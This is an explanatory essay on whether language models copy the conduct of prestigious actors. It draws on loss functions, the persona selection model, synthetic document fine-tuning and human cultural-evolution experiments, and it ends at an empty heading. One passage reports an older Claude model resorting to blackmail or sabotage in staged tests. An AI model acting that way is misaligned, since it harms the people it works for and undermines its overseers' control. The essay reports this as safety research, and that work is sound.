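# Do language models preferentially imitate high-status actors in their training data?

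## How a language model picks up behavior from text

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Nearly everything it can do comes from its training text, much of which describes how people and institutions act. People tend to copy those whom others admire, a tendency that researchers who study cultural evolution call prestige bias. It is an open question whether language models have a similar bias, so that the conduct of an admired government, firm or university shapes a model more than the same conduct by an obscure one.

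Suppose a powerful national government and the council of an unknown town each have a dispute with a contractor over an unfinished bridge. The government goes straight to court, while the council works with a mediator. Journalists and local residents publish forty articles online about the lawsuit and one about the mediation, and a developer later includes them all in a language model's training set. Someone then asks the model what to do about a contractor who has walked off the job. If the model suggests going to court, that could be because a powerful government did so, or because the training set contained more articles about the lawsuit.

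### Pretraining and its loss

Before training, a developer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a mathematical account of how these systems work, gives a typical vocabulary size of about ten thousand tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of documents and repeatedly adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

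The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives it in its simplest form, for a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30, and at a probability of 1 it adds nothing.

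The formula has no term for who wrote a document or who did what in it. A token in a story about the government's lawsuit counts exactly as much as a token in the council's minutes. Human readers adjust for the source of what they read, whereas language models "process all content as equivalent samples" (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*).

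The loss rewards matching the proportions in the text. Suppose the words "to settle the matter, they went to" appear 41 times with no hint of who "they" are, followed 40 times by "court" and once by "mediation". If the model gives "court" a probability of $p$ and "mediation" a probability of $1-p$, these passages add $-40 \log p - \log(1-p)$ to the loss, which is smallest at $p = 40/41$, or about 0.98. The model favors "court", the government's choice, because it appears more often, and would favor it just as strongly if everyone who wrote about the government despised it. This is a frequency effect, in which the model learns a behavior because it appears often, regardless of who shows it.

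When the text says who acted, as it usually does, the loss is lowest for a model that predicts "court" after a mention of the government and "mediation" after a mention of the council. A model that fits the text well has therefore learned both ways of settling a dispute and which actor uses which. Whose way it adopts is only in question when the prompt is about somebody else, such as a third city, or when the model itself is advising a user. The training loss doesn't determine the answer, because two models could fit the training documents equally well but generalize differently, and so give different advice about the contractor.

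Any effect of status therefore has to come from the training data or from what the model has already learned. Powerful actors take up more of the data because they get more coverage, other sites copy that coverage, and a developer who filters for quality may keep more of it. A good predictor will also learn which actors people admire, because knowing that people admire a certain government helps to predict what they will write about it. The model could in principle use that knowledge when it generalizes to a new case, though the loss does not require it to.

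How much a model learns from a new document also depends on what it has already learned. In a standard model, each training example pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. This factor is 0.02 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.98, and 0.9 for one it gave a probability of 0.1. The fortieth article about the lawsuit therefore changes the model less than the first. An odd move by an obscure council can change the parameters more per document than a familiar move by a great power.

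A model can also use a document's source if the text includes it. Gao and colleagues put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90 percent of training, and left the addresses out for the last 10 percent. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Adding an address to the questions also affected the finished model's performance. It scored 60.9 percent on a test of common sense with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. After trials with scrambled addresses, Gao and colleagues concluded that the addresses mainly help the model group documents from the same place, which it can do without any notion of reputation.

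### From a predictor to the Assistant

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues whatever document it is given. To do that well, it has to keep track of the people in the document. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrate this with a story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Continuing that story sensibly requires some understanding of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate in this way personas.

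A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot. Early researchers gave one a transcript of fourteen conversations between a person and a helpful "Assistant", added a new question at the end, and let the model predict the reply. The model was still only continuing a document, but the transcript made a helpful answer the most likely continuation.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it again on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. When that dataset consists of example dialogues, this is called supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token, just as pretraining does, but on much less text of much higher quality. The loss is the same as the one above, so it still has no term for status.

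Post-training is what developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into a product. Besides supervised fine-tuning, it usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, people or an automated grader score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The objective in reinforcement learning is different because it includes a judgment of the reply. If graders favored answers that sound like a diplomat or a professor, the model could learn to imitate high-status speakers, but this would result from the graders' preferences rather than from how the model learns from its training text.

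By default, users of a chat model talk to the Assistant, a character shaped by post-training. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the AI assistant, their term for the whole deployed system. The distinction matters for the government and the council because a model asked to write a speech for the government's lawyer can draw on everything it has read about that government, whereas the Assistant answers when a user asks for advice.

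### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate diverse characters during pretraining, and post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues published this account in February 2026 and credited the idea to several earlier writers.

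They state it more exactly in the language of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over characters, and so with various hypotheses about who the Assistant might be. Each training example, a prompt $x$ with a reply $y$, acts as evidence. It raises the weight of the characters who would have given that reply and lowers the weight of the rest. Written out as Bayes' rule, for a character $c$:

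$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)$$

Researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating for example that the United States had 38 states. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how such a narrow dataset can have this effect. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99 percent probability to the Assistant being a modern speaker and 1 percent to it being a Victorian. Suppose also that a Victorian uses the archaic name half the time and a modern speaker uses it once in a thousand times. After a single example, the probability that the Assistant is a Victorian rises to $0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099)$, or about 83 percent, and the model takes on the other traits of a Victorian too.

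This account gives esteem no separate role. In the two disputes, the government's lawsuit should influence the Assistant's behavior to the extent that the Assistant is the sort of character who would act as that government does. An admired but overbearing state might then have little influence on a character whom post-training has made patient and obliging, while an unknown mediator might have a good deal. Prestige could still matter indirectly, by affecting which characters the model has learned well or which ones it treats as similar to the Assistant.

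Pretraining text should matter most in situations that post-training barely covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came to this view in *Teaching Claude Why*, which studied why an older Claude model sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in staged tests. The model's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, but in the tests it acted on its own with tools. The researchers think that in such gaps the model falls back on what its pretraining text led it to expect of an AI. In one test, it behaved markedly worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Many everyday norms may fall in similar gaps, since few developers write training dialogues about subjects such as bridge contractors.

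Marks and colleagues do not claim that their account is complete. They accept that post-training can teach new skills and that the model can play its character badly or drop it. Some of their own observations fit poorly with the idea that a post-trained model is still only a predictor. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model made the coin land on the harmless task 88 percent of the time and on the poisoning 1 percent, even though it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Over many versions of the test, its base model mostly stayed near even odds. More recently, *Story Imprinting* (2026) reported experiments with short stories that complicate the account further. The account is still a useful first guess about where a behavior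 will spread, and the later experiments don't require it to be more than that.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The obvious way to test for a status effect would be to pretrain two models on collections of text that differ only in who did what, but few can afford this. Gao and colleagues ran each of their pretraining experiments only once because of the cost, even though their models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Real web text also has too many confounds to isolate the effect of status. The government and the council differ in how many pages mention them, who writes those pages and in what tone, so a model's leaning toward one of them could have many causes.

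Researchers therefore take a finished model and train it a little more on text they control. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents that all take a chosen claim for granted, and a second model trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe. It starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model uses this description to generate kinds of document (news articles, textbooks and so on), then ideas for each kind, then full texts, which it criticizes and revises. The training set mixes 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and a marker is placed in front of each synthetic document. Without the web pages and the markers, the trained model tends to bring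 up the new fact where it isn't relevant.

Beliefs implanted this way often behave like real knowledge. The trained models used the false baking temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven, and they mostly kept their implanted beliefs when a second model argued against them. The method works less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe in an inverse-cube law of gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could point out the error when asked to criticize a text that stated the law.

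Training on documents can change a model's behavior as well as its beliefs. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail in staged tests fell from 65 to 19 percent. They also found that documents taught the content of those principles better than chat transcripts did. Their explanation is that a model learns most of its true facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar facts may teach it that the Assistant makes things up.

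A researcher could use this method to test the bridge dispute by generating several thousand reports of an actor taking a contractor to court, then making two copies that are identical except that one names the government and the other names the council. Any difference between the models trained on each copy would then come from the name. The experiment would need relatively little data. Apollo Research, a safety lab, reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that it usually uses about 9,600 documents, or 20.5 million tokens. One of Gao and colleagues' small models was trained on 160 billion tokens, nearly 8,000 times as many.

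Small synthetic datasets can give misleading results. Machine-written documents carry the habits of the model that wrote them. Apollo's researchers, for example, counted 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic text. They also often found that a model could recite an implanted fact when asked but still ignored it in a task where it applied. A test that finds no effect of status on behavior may therefore reflect this problem rather than an absence of prestige bias. An effect that does appear may be larger than pretraining would produce, because a few thousand documents on one theme make up most or all of the fine-tuning data but would be a tiny fraction of the pretraining data. *Story Imprinting* reports that some of its stories had a substantially weaker influence on the model when mixed with text resembling pretraining data.

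## Prestige bias in human learning

Cultural evolution researchers study how skills, beliefs and customs spread as people copy one another. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) recounts a 1988 model in which people who copy at random need not end up better off than people who work everything out alone. Copying helps when learners are selective about whom they copy. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) proposed that people evolved to make this choice partly by noticing whom others admire.

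### The theory

The theory starts from the fact that skill is hard to judge. Suppose a newcomer to a village wants to learn to hunt. The best hunter brings home meat on 40 percent of days and an average hunter on 25 percent. If the newcomer watches both for a day, there is a 30 percent chance that only the best hunter succeeds and a 15 percent chance that only the average one does. On the remaining 55 percent of days, both succeed or both fail, and the newcomer learns nothing about who is better.

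The other villagers have watched these hunters for years. They listen to the best one, bring him gifts and follow him around, and the newcomer can see all this in an afternoon. Other people's attention and deference are therefore an easily observed cue to skill. Following the cue helps a learner as long as people defer to those who are skilled. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the theory and its evidence, adds that the cue is worth using only when learning the skill alone would be difficult or risky and the learner can't simply see who succeeds.

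People also defer to experts in exchange for access to them. A good hunter has knowledge that others want, so they offer him respect, help and favors in return for time in his company, and newcomers see them doing so. In their review, Jiménez and Mesoudi cite a study of four-person student project groups that fits this part of the theory. Students who thought they had little expertise gave more help to the members they saw as experts. Jiménez and Mesoudi also point out that if everyone courts the same expert, each of them gets very little of the expert's time.

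Learners also copy more than they need. A hunter's success might come from his bows, his tracking, his diet or how well he sleeps, and an onlooker can't easily tell which. The safest policy is to copy much of what he does, including things that probably don't help, such as wearing a charm. This part of the theory would explain why people might listen to a singer's opinions on medicine. It is also the part most relevant to behavioral norms, because people rarely admire a government for how it treats its contractors but may copy that too.

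Field evidence is mixed on whether prestige tracks skill. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with better reputations as hunters had better aim, could pull a stronger bow and recognized more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. When researchers asked Tsimane villagers in the Bolivian Amazon to list the important men in their village, knowledge of medicinal plants did not predict who was listed. Jiménez and Mesoudi doubt this was a fair test, because 72 percent of the nominations went to men with formal positions, who may have had power without being much admired.

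### Prestige and dominance

Prestige is status that others grant freely because they admire someone's skill, knowledge or success. Dominance is status held through force, threats or control of resources. People defer to a dominant person to avoid harm, and to a prestigious one to learn from them or gain other benefits. Many social animals have dominance hierarchies, but Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige was probably unique to humans.

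A feared dictator has dominance. His subjects watch him closely and applaud his speeches, but many would stop if the secret police disappeared. He also has prestige among any sincere admirers. Dominance and prestige are harder to tell apart in text than in real life, because written praise given under threat can look just like praise given freely.

A respected surgeon has prestige because colleagues watch her operate in order to learn and patients recommend her without pressure. She also has some dominance if she decides which trainees keep their jobs. A trainee who copies her stitching may be learning from her or trying to please her.

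People watch a film star by choice, and those who admire her acting grant her prestige. Fame is broader than prestige, since people also follow stars they despise. Prestige also depends on the audience. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that a successful footballer may have no prestige among people who don't care for football.

Powerful governments and large firms are dominant almost by definition, but they may not have prestige. Experiments often don't separate the two. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe one in which five-year-olds watched adults take a sticker out of a transparent box, using some pointless steps. The children copied more of the pointless steps from their head teacher than from a visiting researcher or a stranger. They may have copied her because they admired her, but she was also familiar and in charge.

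Other experiments define prestige more narrowly. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, warn that "prestige bias" is a technical term for learning from whoever gets more attention or freely given deference from other learners. In their experiments, the two adults differ only in that bystanders look at the "prestigious" one.

### Other biases that can look the same

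Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people because others admire them. A beginner at a tennis club who buys the same racket as the club's most admired player shows this bias only if they would have chosen differently had the others admired someone else. The beginner may instead be following a frequency effect, buying the racket because most people at the club have one. Conformist bias is a stronger version, in which a learner copies the majority more often than its share would suggest, for example nine times in ten when three quarters of the members use that racket. Success bias means copying whoever gets the best results, such as the player who wins the most matches. Similarity bias means copying people who resemble the learner, such as a player from the same town. A content bias is a tendency to pick up some kinds of material whoever passes it on, as when the beginner likes large rackets.

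### Two kinds of cue, and two simulations

Researchers divide the signs of prestige into two kinds. First-order cues are features of the person, such as a job title, a Harvard degree, a suit or a confident manner. Second-order cues are how much other people watch, copy or defer to that person. In text, a first-order cue might be the phrase "Nobel laureate" or an official letterhead, while second-order cues could include citations, links, quotations and admiring profiles. Second-order cues are harder to fake because they depend on the behavior of many other people. But in text they make it harder to separate the effect of prestige from the effect of being mentioned often, because every citation or profile also adds a mention of the person.

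*Biased transmission*, a tutorial chapter on simulating cultural change, contains a simple model based on a fixed status. Each of $N$ individuals has one of two traits, A or B, and either high or low status. In every generation, each individual picks a demonstrator (the person to copy) from the generation before and takes on that demonstrator's trait. High-status individuals have a weight of 1 in this choice, and low-status individuals have a smaller weight, $p_{\text{low}}$. If $a$ of the $H$ high-status individuals and $b$ of the $L$ low-status individuals have trait A, the chance that a learner ends up with A is

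$$P(A) = \frac{a + p_{\text{low}}\, b}{H + p_{\text{low}}\, L}$$

In a population of 100 with five high-status members and a $p_{\text{low}}$ of 0.01, learners copy one of those five $5/5.95$, or 84 percent, of the time. If three of the five and 20 of the other 95 have trait A, then 23 percent of the population starts with A. Each learner has a $3.2/5.95$, or 54 percent, chance of acquiring it, so A's share will on average more than double in one generation.

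The high-status individuals copy too. After this point, the expected share of A stays at 54 percent, but the actual share drifts randomly until one trait has replaced the other. A therefore has a 54 percent chance of replacing B, compared with 23 percent if everyone had the same weight, even though nothing in the simulation makes A better than B.

The chapter's own runs used a strong prestige bias, with a $p_{\text{low}}$ of 0.0001. In populations of 100, one trait quickly took over, usually the one that more high-status individuals had at the start. But trait A won some runs after starting with only a quarter of the high-status individuals, and lost others after starting with 80 percent. In populations of 10,000 with about 50 high-status members, one trait still took over, whereas both stayed near half under unbiased copying. With that many demonstrators, however, the starting shares hardly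 predicted which trait would win.

Nakata and colleagues compared the two kinds of cue directly. In their simulation, the chance that a learner picks agent $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{v_k^{\,\xi}}{\sum_j v_j^{\,\xi}}$$

where $v_k$ is the agent's prestige and $\xi$ is the strength of the bias. At $\xi = 0$ the choice is random. In the first-order version, ten of the 100 agents have a prestige of 10 and the rest have a prestige of 1, and these values never change. The ten then attract 22 percent of the copying at $\xi = 0.4$ and 53 percent at $\xi = 1$. In the second-order version, all agents start out equal, and an agent's prestige is the number of times others have copied it before. Being copied leads to being copied again.

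This feedback matters when traits occasionally change at random. With a 1 percent chance of a random change and $\xi = 0.4$, neither trait stayed dominant for long in the first-order version. In the second-order version, one trait took over and then abruptly gave way to the other. At $\xi = 1$, more than 80 percent of the population could switch in a single step. Nakata and colleagues think the main reason is that prestige becomes very unequal, so a chance change in one heavily copied agent spreads to almost everyone. They compare this to fast-moving trends on social media.

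### Experiments on whom people copy

In their first study, Chudek and colleagues showed 23 children, aged about four, a video of two adults playing with the same toy in different ways. Two bystanders watched one of the adults for ten seconds and ignored the other. In later clips, the adults appeared separately and made opposite choices, such as whether to put balls or blocks into a new toy. The child then chose between the same options. The odds of copying an adult were 2.4 times as high if the bystanders had watched her (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.6). The effect appeared for toys and for food and drink, but not for the names of new objects.

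The children did not seem to be aware of the cue. In a second study, with 48 children, only 22 would say which adult the bystanders had looked at, and only 12 of those were right. The children were also no keener to play with that adult. This suggests that a very slight sign of attention can influence a child's choices, though with so few children the size of the effect is uncertain.

Jiménez and Mesoudi review a later experiment that did not find the same effect. Children aged two to seven watched two adults, one of whom had an attentive audience, get stickers out of a puzzle box. The children copied unnecessary steps from both adults equally. They also showed no preference for the adult who said she had won more stickers, so the task may have been a poor test of whether children are selective about whom they copy.

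In a 2012 study, adults designed virtual arrowheads and could copy designs from four others. They favored designs that other people had supposedly spent longer looking at. When the researchers added the designs' actual scores, participants used the scores and the viewing times about equally, even though the viewing times had nothing to do with success. According to the theory, they should have switched to the scores. Jiménez and Mesoudi suspect that participants had got used to the viewing times, because the scores appeared only in the last of three rounds.

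*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this problem by letting prestige arise during the experiment. In the study, 269 people played a quiz in groups of up to ten. On each of 100 questions, a player could answer themselves or copy another player's answer. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them in the first part of the quiz.

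In one condition, the early copiers had seen everyone's scores, so the copy counts were informative. When players who later wanted to copy someone could look at either these counts or random ID numbers, the researchers' statistical model estimated the probability of choosing the counts at about 96 percent. When players could choose between the counts and the scores themselves, that probability was about 3 percent. The theory predicts this pattern. In a control condition, the early copiers had seen only random ID numbers, which made the counts worthless. The estimated probability of choosing the counts was still about 83 percent, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out that players had no preference.

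The quiz also showed that the best performers can go without prestige. The three highest scorers in the experiment were in the control condition, where nobody could see scores, and others copied them only two, three and five times. Players who could use informative counts copied on only 13.5 percent of the later questions, and did not reliably score higher than the control group.

### Prestige against content

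These experiments gave people few cues besides prestige, which matters less when the material itself is appealing. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) had 163 British and American adults listen to two invented creation stories, one in Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of British English, and the other in a low-prestige regional accent from the listener's own country. Participants retold each story after a five-minute memory game.

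The prestigious accent raised the odds of recalling a piece of the story by a factor of 1.16. Content biases with significant effects raised the odds by factors ranging from 1.86 for information about survival to 7.56 for biological impossibilities. If a listener would otherwise recall a detail 14 percent of the time, the accent raises that to about 16 percent, while a biological impossibility raises it to about 55 percent. The accent's effect was clearest for details that carried none of the content biases. Listeners recalled moral content, which included norms, taboos and punishments, least often, at 6.6 percent.

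The experiment measured memory, not imitation, and an accent may be a weak sign that someone knows about creation stories. An accent also isn't a pure sign of prestige. Listeners' ratings of the accents' prestige covered how "powerful" a speaker seemed as well as how "reputable", so they partly measured dominance.

Acerbi and Tehrani (2018), in *Did Einstein Really Say that?*, found even less prestige bias. They collected 60 little-known quotations about love, money, science and other topics, and asked 161 people to choose the more inspiring of two, one randomly given a famous name and the other an invented name. The famous names made no significant difference, even when a quotation about science had a famous scientist's name attached. How often people had chosen a quotation without a name was a good predictor of how often it was chosen with one. In a further test, 190 people rated the same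 six quotations, and a famous name raised the ratings only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. Telling people that a quotation was popular had a small effect.

People attribute many sayings to Einstein that he never said. One is that insanity means doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting a different result, which Acerbi and Tehrani trace to a 1981 Narcotics Anonymous pamphlet. They suggest that a good line spreads first, and that people who forget where it came from then credit someone they have heard of. If so, text will contain many successful ideas credited to famous people whose fame did not help the ideas spread.

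Choosing a quotation takes no expertise and a wrong choice has no consequences, so people had little reason to rely on an author's reputation. Jiménez and Mesoudi add that participants may have mistaken the invented names for those of eminent people they hadn't heard of. Liking a quotation is also different from adopting a practice.

### Whether prestige carries over to other fields

A film star's views on vaccines matter to the theory of prestige bias because her prestige comes from a different field. Henrich and Gil-White wrote that prestigious people have influence beyond their own field, but also that someone who doesn't care about grass hockey may not defer to a brilliant player.

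In their second study, Chudek and colleagues had bystanders watch one of two adults either using objects or choosing food. Children later copied the watched adult 69 percent of the time when tested on the same kind of task, but 52 percent of the time, no better than chance, when tested on the other kind. If they had simply remembered that adult more vividly, they should have copied her in both kinds of test.

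Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, ran a version of the quiz with 397 adults and four topics: geography, art history, languages and estimating weights. Players who wanted to copy someone strongly preferred to see how often others had copied each player on the same topic. When that was unavailable, they preferred the count for all topics together to the count for one different topic, and they preferred the count for a different topic to a random ID number. But when a different topic's count was the best information available, players copied on only 7 percent of questions, compared with 14 to 20 percent in the other conditions. Players therefore used prestige from one topic to decide whom to copy on another, but only as a last resort. Some carryover was sensible here, because people who did well on one topic tended to do well on the others.

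Familiarity with a field can make people more sensitive to prestige within it. In a study that Jiménez and Mesoudi discuss, art experts liked portraits more when told that the works belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, while laypeople mostly went by how attractive the faces were. But people often set general prestige aside when they can see who is good at the task. For example, when members of volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs, had to choose one person to play a bonus quiz round for the group, they chose the highest scorer over the most respected member.

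Jiménez and Mesoudi call the evidence for prestige bias mixed, and experiments since their review support a fairly narrow version of the hypothesis. People copy those whom others copy or watch, sometimes strongly, when the task is hard, mistakes matter, nobody can see who succeeds, and the prestige comes from the same field as the task. Outside those conditions the effect is small or absent. Prestige bias may be less common in daily life than its fame suggests, because Jiménez and Mesoudi report that accounts of traditional societies offer little support for it, though early anthropologists may not have been looking. The experiments also dealt almost entirely with individual demonstrators and with choices such as quiz answers, snacks and quotations, so they provide little direct evidence on whether people adopt the norms of an admired government or firm.

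## What the hypothesis claims about a model, and how to test it

Saying that a language model "imitates" a government that sues its contractors could mean several things. The model may have learned what the government does, and so predict "court" when a document mentions the government and an unfinished bridge. It may be able to play the government when a user asks, for instance by writing a stern letter as its lawyer. Or it may have adopted the government's behavior, so that the Assistant recommends suing to a user who has never mentioned a government.

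A model gains such knowledge by learning to predict its training text, and it becomes able to play characters early in that training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors in OLMo-3, an open model, after 0.22 percent of its pretraining. These vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Post-training changed how the model expressed the traits but did not erase the directions. A model may therefore be able to act like a great power even if its Assistant never does. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes the same distinction when it scores how strongly a model's replies express a persona. The score can be low under the default Assistant prompt and high when the prompt asks for that persona.

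The hypothesis that models have a prestige bias concerns only what they adopt, so a test prompt must not mention the actor and must let the Assistant reply in its default role. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view on which post-training shapes the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, including whatever values those fragments contain. In those terms, the hypothesis is that admired actors contribute more to the Assistant than their share of the training text would suggest.

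### The exact hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis predicts that the Assistant becomes more likely to adopt an actor's behavior when the training documents give that actor higher standing, meaning that other people admire the actor more. The prediction applies when only the standing changes, and the number of documents, their wording and the behavior stay the same.

A model could act like the powerful for five other reasons. Powerful actors appear in more documents (frequency), and a developer's quality filter may keep more of those documents (curation). The model may also have learned to give more weight to certain sources, in which case the document's writer matters rather than the actor it describes. It may imitate an actor who resembles the Assistant, or it may be biased toward the behavior itself, regardless of who performs it (content bias).

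| Rival explanation | Test that separates it from prestige | Prediction of the rival | Prediction of prestige bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Give both actors the same number of documents | No preference | The admired actor's behavior wins |
| Curation | Train on all the documents, unfiltered, in equal numbers | The preference disappears | The preference remains |
| Trust in sources | Keep the publisher the same and change the actor | No change | Adoption rises with the actor's standing |
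| Resemblance to the Assistant | Pit an admired actor unlike the Assistant against an obscure one like it | The obscure actor's behavior wins | The admired actor's behavior wins |
| Content | Swap which actor does what | The same behavior wins both times | The winner changes with the swap |

Several of these can be true at once, so a good experiment estimates how much prestige adds to the others. The wording of the test prompt could also affect the result. *Context congruence*, a study of human cultural transmission, proposes that people favor whatever they learned in a context like the present one, without judging it or the person who showed it. A language model might do something similar, so if the question about the contractor reads like a government memo, that resemblance alone could bring out the government's habits.

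### A weight for prestige

Suppose that 9,000 training documents show a government taking contractors to court (behavior A) and 1,000 show ordinary citizens going to a mediator (behavior B). A model that only mirrors these frequencies will recommend court nine times in ten. An observer might conclude that the model has a prestige bias, because it usually recommends what the government does.

To separate the two effects, let each document about the high-standing actor count as much as $k$ documents about the low-standing one. The Assistant then adopts the high-standing actor's behavior in a share of cases equal to

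$$s = \frac{k \, n_{\text{high}}}{k \, n_{\text{high}} + n_{\text{low}}}$$

where $n_{\text{high}}$ and $n_{\text{low}}$ are the numbers of documents. A $k$ of 1 means that standing makes no difference, and prestige bias means a $k$ above 1. With the counts above, a $k$ of 1 gives 90 percent. But a $k$ of one third still gives $3{,}000/4{,}000$, or 75 percent. A model that heavily discounted the government's example would still follow it most of the time.

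With equal counts, the share becomes $k/(k+1)$, or 50 percent when standing makes no difference. Equal counts also make a small bias easier to see. Raising $k$ from 1 to 1.2 moves the share from 50 to 54.5 percent, but only from 90 to 91.5 percent when the counts are 9,000 and 1,000.

Equal counts don't rule out a content bias, because the model might lean toward court whoever goes there. Swapping the labels deals with this. The researcher trains one copy of the model on documents in which the government sues and the citizens mediate, and another on the same documents with the two actors exchanged. If the model's leaning toward court multiplies the odds of recommending it by $c$, those odds are $ck$ in the first copy and $c/k$ in the second. Dividing one by the other removes $c$:

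$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\text{odds}_1}{\text{odds}_2}}$$

Suppose the first copy recommends court in 75 percent of its replies and the second in 57 percent. The odds are 3 and about 1.33, so $k$ is 1.5 and $c$ is 2. A researcher who had trained only the first copy would have estimated $k$ as 3.

Real training runs suggest that equal counts are a sound baseline. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each appearing once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models split their probability almost evenly between the correct and wrong solutions. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution got between 49 and 51 percent.

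When the counts were unequal, the models favored the more common version by more than its share of the solutions. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the models ranked the false version higher in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent they did so in 90 percent. Putting those figures into the formula for $s$ would give a $k$ of 1.7 and 2.3, even though the experiment had no actors. The figures show how often the model ranked the false version higher, not how often it would produce it, but many tests of behavior also record only a model's top choice. Krestnikov also found that the larger models, at least, favored wrong solutions less when those solutions were random than when they were consistent. The two actors in a prestige experiment should therefore behave equally consistently.

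Another problem is that swapping real names, such as those of universities, changes more than prestige. "Harvard" brings with it everything the model has learned about Harvard, including how trustworthy and how similar to the Assistant it is. An invented actor avoids this if the documents themselves establish its standing. They could give the council a grand title or describe how others treat it, a distinction that Nakata and colleagues draw. For example, one version could mention that engineers travel from other cities to learn from the council, and the other that engineers seldom visit. To test dominance instead, the documents could state that other towns obey the council because it controls their funding.

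The admiration should also be for something other than the behavior being tested. If the engineers admire how the council settles disputes, the documents directly recommend mediation, and a model could learn that mediation is a good idea without any prestige bias. Having the engineers admire the council's parks instead avoids this problem. It also makes the test harder to pass, because prestige in one field only weakly affects whom people imitate in another.

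### Content biases in a language model

Cultural evolution researchers have applied one of their standard methods, the transmission chain, to a language model. In a transmission chain, one person retells a story to the next, as in the game of telephone, and the researcher records what survives. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked ChatGPT-3 to summarize a story, then summarize that summary, then summarize the result. They ran five preregistered experiments (with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance), each with five chains, using material from earlier studies of people.

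The model retained more of the kinds of details that people tend to retain. Its retention rate was about 6 percentage points higher for details that fit gender stereotypes than for those that didn't, 12 points higher for negative events than for positive ones, and 32 points higher for social information than for nonsocial information. The gap was largest for threats, at 52 points. The model also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively, for example by describing a man who takes an old woman's bag as a thief.

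The fifth experiment used the two creation stories that Berl and colleagues had played to people in high- and low-prestige accents. The model favored negative, social and biologically impossible details, as people had. But it received the stories as text, without the accents that were the only sign of prestige in the original, so this experiment didn't test prestige, and neither did the other four. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* ran similar chains with several kinds of instruction and tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of the texts.

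Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training material. People preferentially retell threats and gossip, so the model learns from text in which these are common. An apparent prestige bias could arise the same way. If people copy admired actors and then write about what they do, the admired actors' behavior will take up more of the text, and a model with a $k$ of exactly 1 will pick it up. The model would then appear to have a prestige bias, though the bias was in the people who wrote the text.

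The experiments used one early version of ChatGPT and a single prompt to shorten the story. Keeping information in a summary is also quite different from adopting it in the model's own behavior.

### Copying among model agents

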